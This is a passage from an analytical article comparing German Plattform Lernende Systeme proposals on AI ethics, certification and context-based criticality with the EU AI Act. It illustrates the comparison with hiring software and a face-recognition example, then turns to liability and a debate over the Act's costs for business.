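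Heesen admits in the same press release that "not all values can always be realised at the same time". Auditors can hardly test whether software disadvantages an ethnic minority without data on ethnicity, which privacy rules discourage companies from collecting. The AI Act lets developers use such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions.

The Act only partly provides a right to object. Article 85 lets anyone complain to the supervisory authority. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation if a decision that significantly affects them relies on certain high-risk systems. Neither article obliges a company to reconsider its decision. The EU's data protection law already gives people the right to request human intervention and contest the result when a machine alone makes a decision.

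The guide mentions a job applicant whom a system rejects because of gender, and a patient whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay for treatment. The applicant can use Article 86 because hiring is on the Act's high-risk list. A patient with private insurance probably cannot, because the list covers pricing and risk assessment in health insurance but does not mention claims.

Heesen and co-authors also want a central register where consumers can look up which products contain AI. The EU's planned public database concentrates on high-risk systems. This narrower scope seems more useful, since a register of all products with AI would now include a large share of all software.

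The guide also tells organisations that use AI to prevent excessive trust in it by keeping up regular checks. Similarly, Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on a machine. The article does not mention under-reliance, which was the more common mistake among Krämer's dermatologists.

### What would a certificate cover?

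Later in 2020, Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel worked out in *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen* how such checks could be organised. Members of all the platform's working groups contributed. The paper defines certification as confirmation by an independent body, usually for a limited time, that a system meets set standards.

The authors recommend certifying either the product alone or both the product and the process behind it. For the hiring software, a product check would examine the training data, the algorithm and the effects on applicants. A process check would examine how the company developed and introduced the software, and whether it involved future users. They are sceptical about certifying individual developers, because the benefit may not justify the cost.

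Every certified system would have to meet minimum criteria:

- transparency and clear responsibility
- safety and reliability
- no avoidable side effects on people, the environment or other systems
- non-discrimination
- privacy
- self-determination, which includes knowing that AI is involved

A voluntary "certification plus" would add sustainability, ease of use, open interfaces and a statement of the system's limits. Surprisingly, the statement of limits is not among the minimum criteria. Those criteria cover a system's overall accuracy, but a recruiter also needs to know whether the hiring software is wrong more often about, say, career changers. The AI Act is stricter and requires information about a high-risk system's limitations.

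The first certification would come before the product goes on sale. Systems that keep learning would need regular retests, like the periodic inspection of a car. Testers could keep a copy of the old version to compare with the current one. If a manufacturer replaced one component, testers might check only that component and how it works with the rest. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial change, but exempts changes that result from learning if the provider planned and documented them in advance.

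Who carries out the check would depend on criticality, meaning how much harm a system could do in the setting where it is used. The authors' examples show where the Act is more lenient:

| System | What Heesen and colleagues suggest | What the AI Act provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spam filter | No certification | No high-risk duties |
| Software that allocates university places | Certification by an accredited independent body | High-risk duties, but the provider checks its own system |
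| Credit scoring by a company with great market power | Certification by a public authority | High-risk duties, but the provider checks its own system |
| Self-driving cars on public roads | Official approval | Approval mainly under separate vehicle law |
| Remote biometric identification | Possibly a ban or restrictions | A ban on live use by police in public places, with exceptions, and high-risk duties for most other uses |

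The argument for the Act's lighter approach is cost. Heesen and colleagues themselves warn that certification could keep start-ups out of the market. They write that even with ordinary software, companies sometimes forgo improvements because certifying them is too expensive. But a provider that checks its own system has a reason to be lenient, and a rejected applicant can't tell whether it was. An outside check therefore seems worthwhile for software that allocates university places, because one system decides for thousands of people. It is harder to justify for a small company that changes its product every week.

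There was also a practical obstacle in November 2020, when the authors found hardly any AI standards specific enough to test against. This was still a problem in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties partly because the necessary standards were late.

The authors also expect certification to create trust among citizens. Krämer's study with Wischnewski gives little support for this, since seals generally made no difference to trust. A better reason to certify systems is that testing can uncover faults and so make the systems more trustworthy, whether or not anyone notices the seal.

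### One face-recognition system in two settings

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft combined a list of high-risk uses with criteria for adding others. Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel responded in *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten* while the European Parliament and the member states were still debating the draft. They support regulating AI according to risk, but want regulators to judge each system in its setting instead of relying on a list.

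In the platform's papers, an AI system's criticality depends on how likely and how severe the harm to individuals and society could be, and on how much freedom people have to avoid the system or correct its mistakes. This includes non-physical harm such as discrimination. Criticality is highest where the possible harm is great and people can do little about it.

The Commission's draft already covered severity, the number of users, people's dependence and vulnerability, whether they can reverse a result, and legal remedies. The authors add how often people use a system, how long a danger lasts and whether anyone can contain it. They also add whether people can opt out or change the settings, know enough to make a real choice, and have alternatives.

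Suppose the same face-recognition software unlocks phones and helps the police search a railway station for suspects:

| Criterion | Unlocking a phone | Searching a station |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | A stranger reads the owner's messages | Police arrest an innocent person |
| Frequency of use | Many times a day on millions of phones | Once for every face that passes |
| Duration and control | The owner can switch it off at once | Passengers cannot stop it, and a false match may spread to other databases |
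| Opting out | The owner can use a PIN | Passengers have to avoid the station |
| Informed choice | The owner set it up | Passengers may not know about it |
| Reversing a mistake | The owner changes the settings, but the stranger has read the messages | Police can release the person but not undo the arrest |
| Alternatives | Other phones and other locks | Perhaps no other station nearby |

The effect of an error rate also depends on the setting. If the software wrongly matches one face in 1,000, a thief who holds a stolen phone up to their own face has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting in. At a station with 100,000 passengers a day, the same rate produces about 100 false alarms a day. Even if five wanted people pass through that day and the software finds them all, about 95% of its alarms point to the wrong person.

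The AI Act has much the same result. It does not treat using face recognition to unlock a phone as high-risk, but it bans the police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for suspects in certain serious crimes.

Less obvious cases would be harder to settle. The phone software is used far more often, so it is the more critical of the two on that criterion, and Heesen and colleagues give no weights for combining the criteria. They concede that it is hardly possible yet to define fixed levels of criticality, because nobody can reliably measure a new system's social harm in advance. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree. Where the state plans no regulation, they would leave the assessment to companies or developers, who have an interest in a low result.

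A list avoids much of this uncertainty, since a company that sells hiring software can look up whether the rules apply. But it catches harmless programs, such as one that only sorts applications by date. The final Act keeps the list and exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people. It also adds a criterion for extending the list, which is whether a human can override the system. Both changes bring the law closer to the paper's position, but there is no evidence that the paper caused either.

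Judging each use separately works less well for the models behind chatbots, because the same model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants. A company that builds a ranking tool on such a model may be unable to inspect it. The Act therefore also places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. The 2021 paper, which predates ChatGPT, proposes no equivalent duties.

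Some systems will cause harm despite every check, so the authors also address liability. They argue that public authorities should bear full responsibility for the systems they use, and that contracts should usually settle liability between companies. For consumers, they suggest leaving responsibility with the manufacturer when a system's criticality is high. The AI Act does not settle who pays compensation. New EU product liability rules, which cover software, apply to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. The Commission withdrew a separate AI liability proposal in 2025.

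### Does the AI Act help or hinder business?

In the 2025 progress report from Plattform Lernende Systeme, two members discuss whether the Act guides companies or holds them back. Corina Apachiţe, who heads AI at the car supplier Aumovio, thinks it does both. The Act's documentation duties come on top of existing ones and could make products more expensive. Fitting AI into the car industry's established procedures could also slow innovation so much that a product is out of date by the time production starts.

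This is the strongest case for lighter rules in the platform's recent work, but it applies only partly to cars. The industry's long development cycles cause much of the delay, and the Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to separate approval law. Apachiţe also sees advantages, because car makers and their suppliers already have strict safety standards, and companies that comply early can show customers and investors that their AI is reliable.

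Ruth Janal, a law professor in Bayreuth, defends the Act's approach. The Act defines high-risk systems mainly by what people use them for, so it does not become outdated whenever the technology changes, and the Commission can add new uses. It also means companies don't face different rules in each member state. American and Chinese developers must also comply if they want to sell in the EU.

Janal warns, however, that international technology companies have often ignored European rules on data protection and competition. If they also ignore the AI Act, the companies that obey it will bear costs their competitors avoid. European companies that complain about the Act therefore have good reason to want it strictly enforced.

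Claudia Eckert, acatech's president, writes in the foreword that Germany should invest in AI for specific fields and could focus on trustworthy systems. This plan suits Germany's many industrial companies better than makers of consumer products. For the latter, Krämer's question of who would pay for trustworthiness remains open. The 2020 ethics guide is somewhat encouraging because SAP, Deutsche Telekom and the start-up datanizing did not see ethical standards as a competitive disadvantage, though all three belong to the platform and were describing their own business.

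The postponement makes Eckert's plan harder to carry out. A company that prepared its hiring software for the original deadline of August 2026 has already paid for compliance, while its competitors can wait until December 2027. Until then, the company has to persuade customers to pay more for checks that the law does not yet require.
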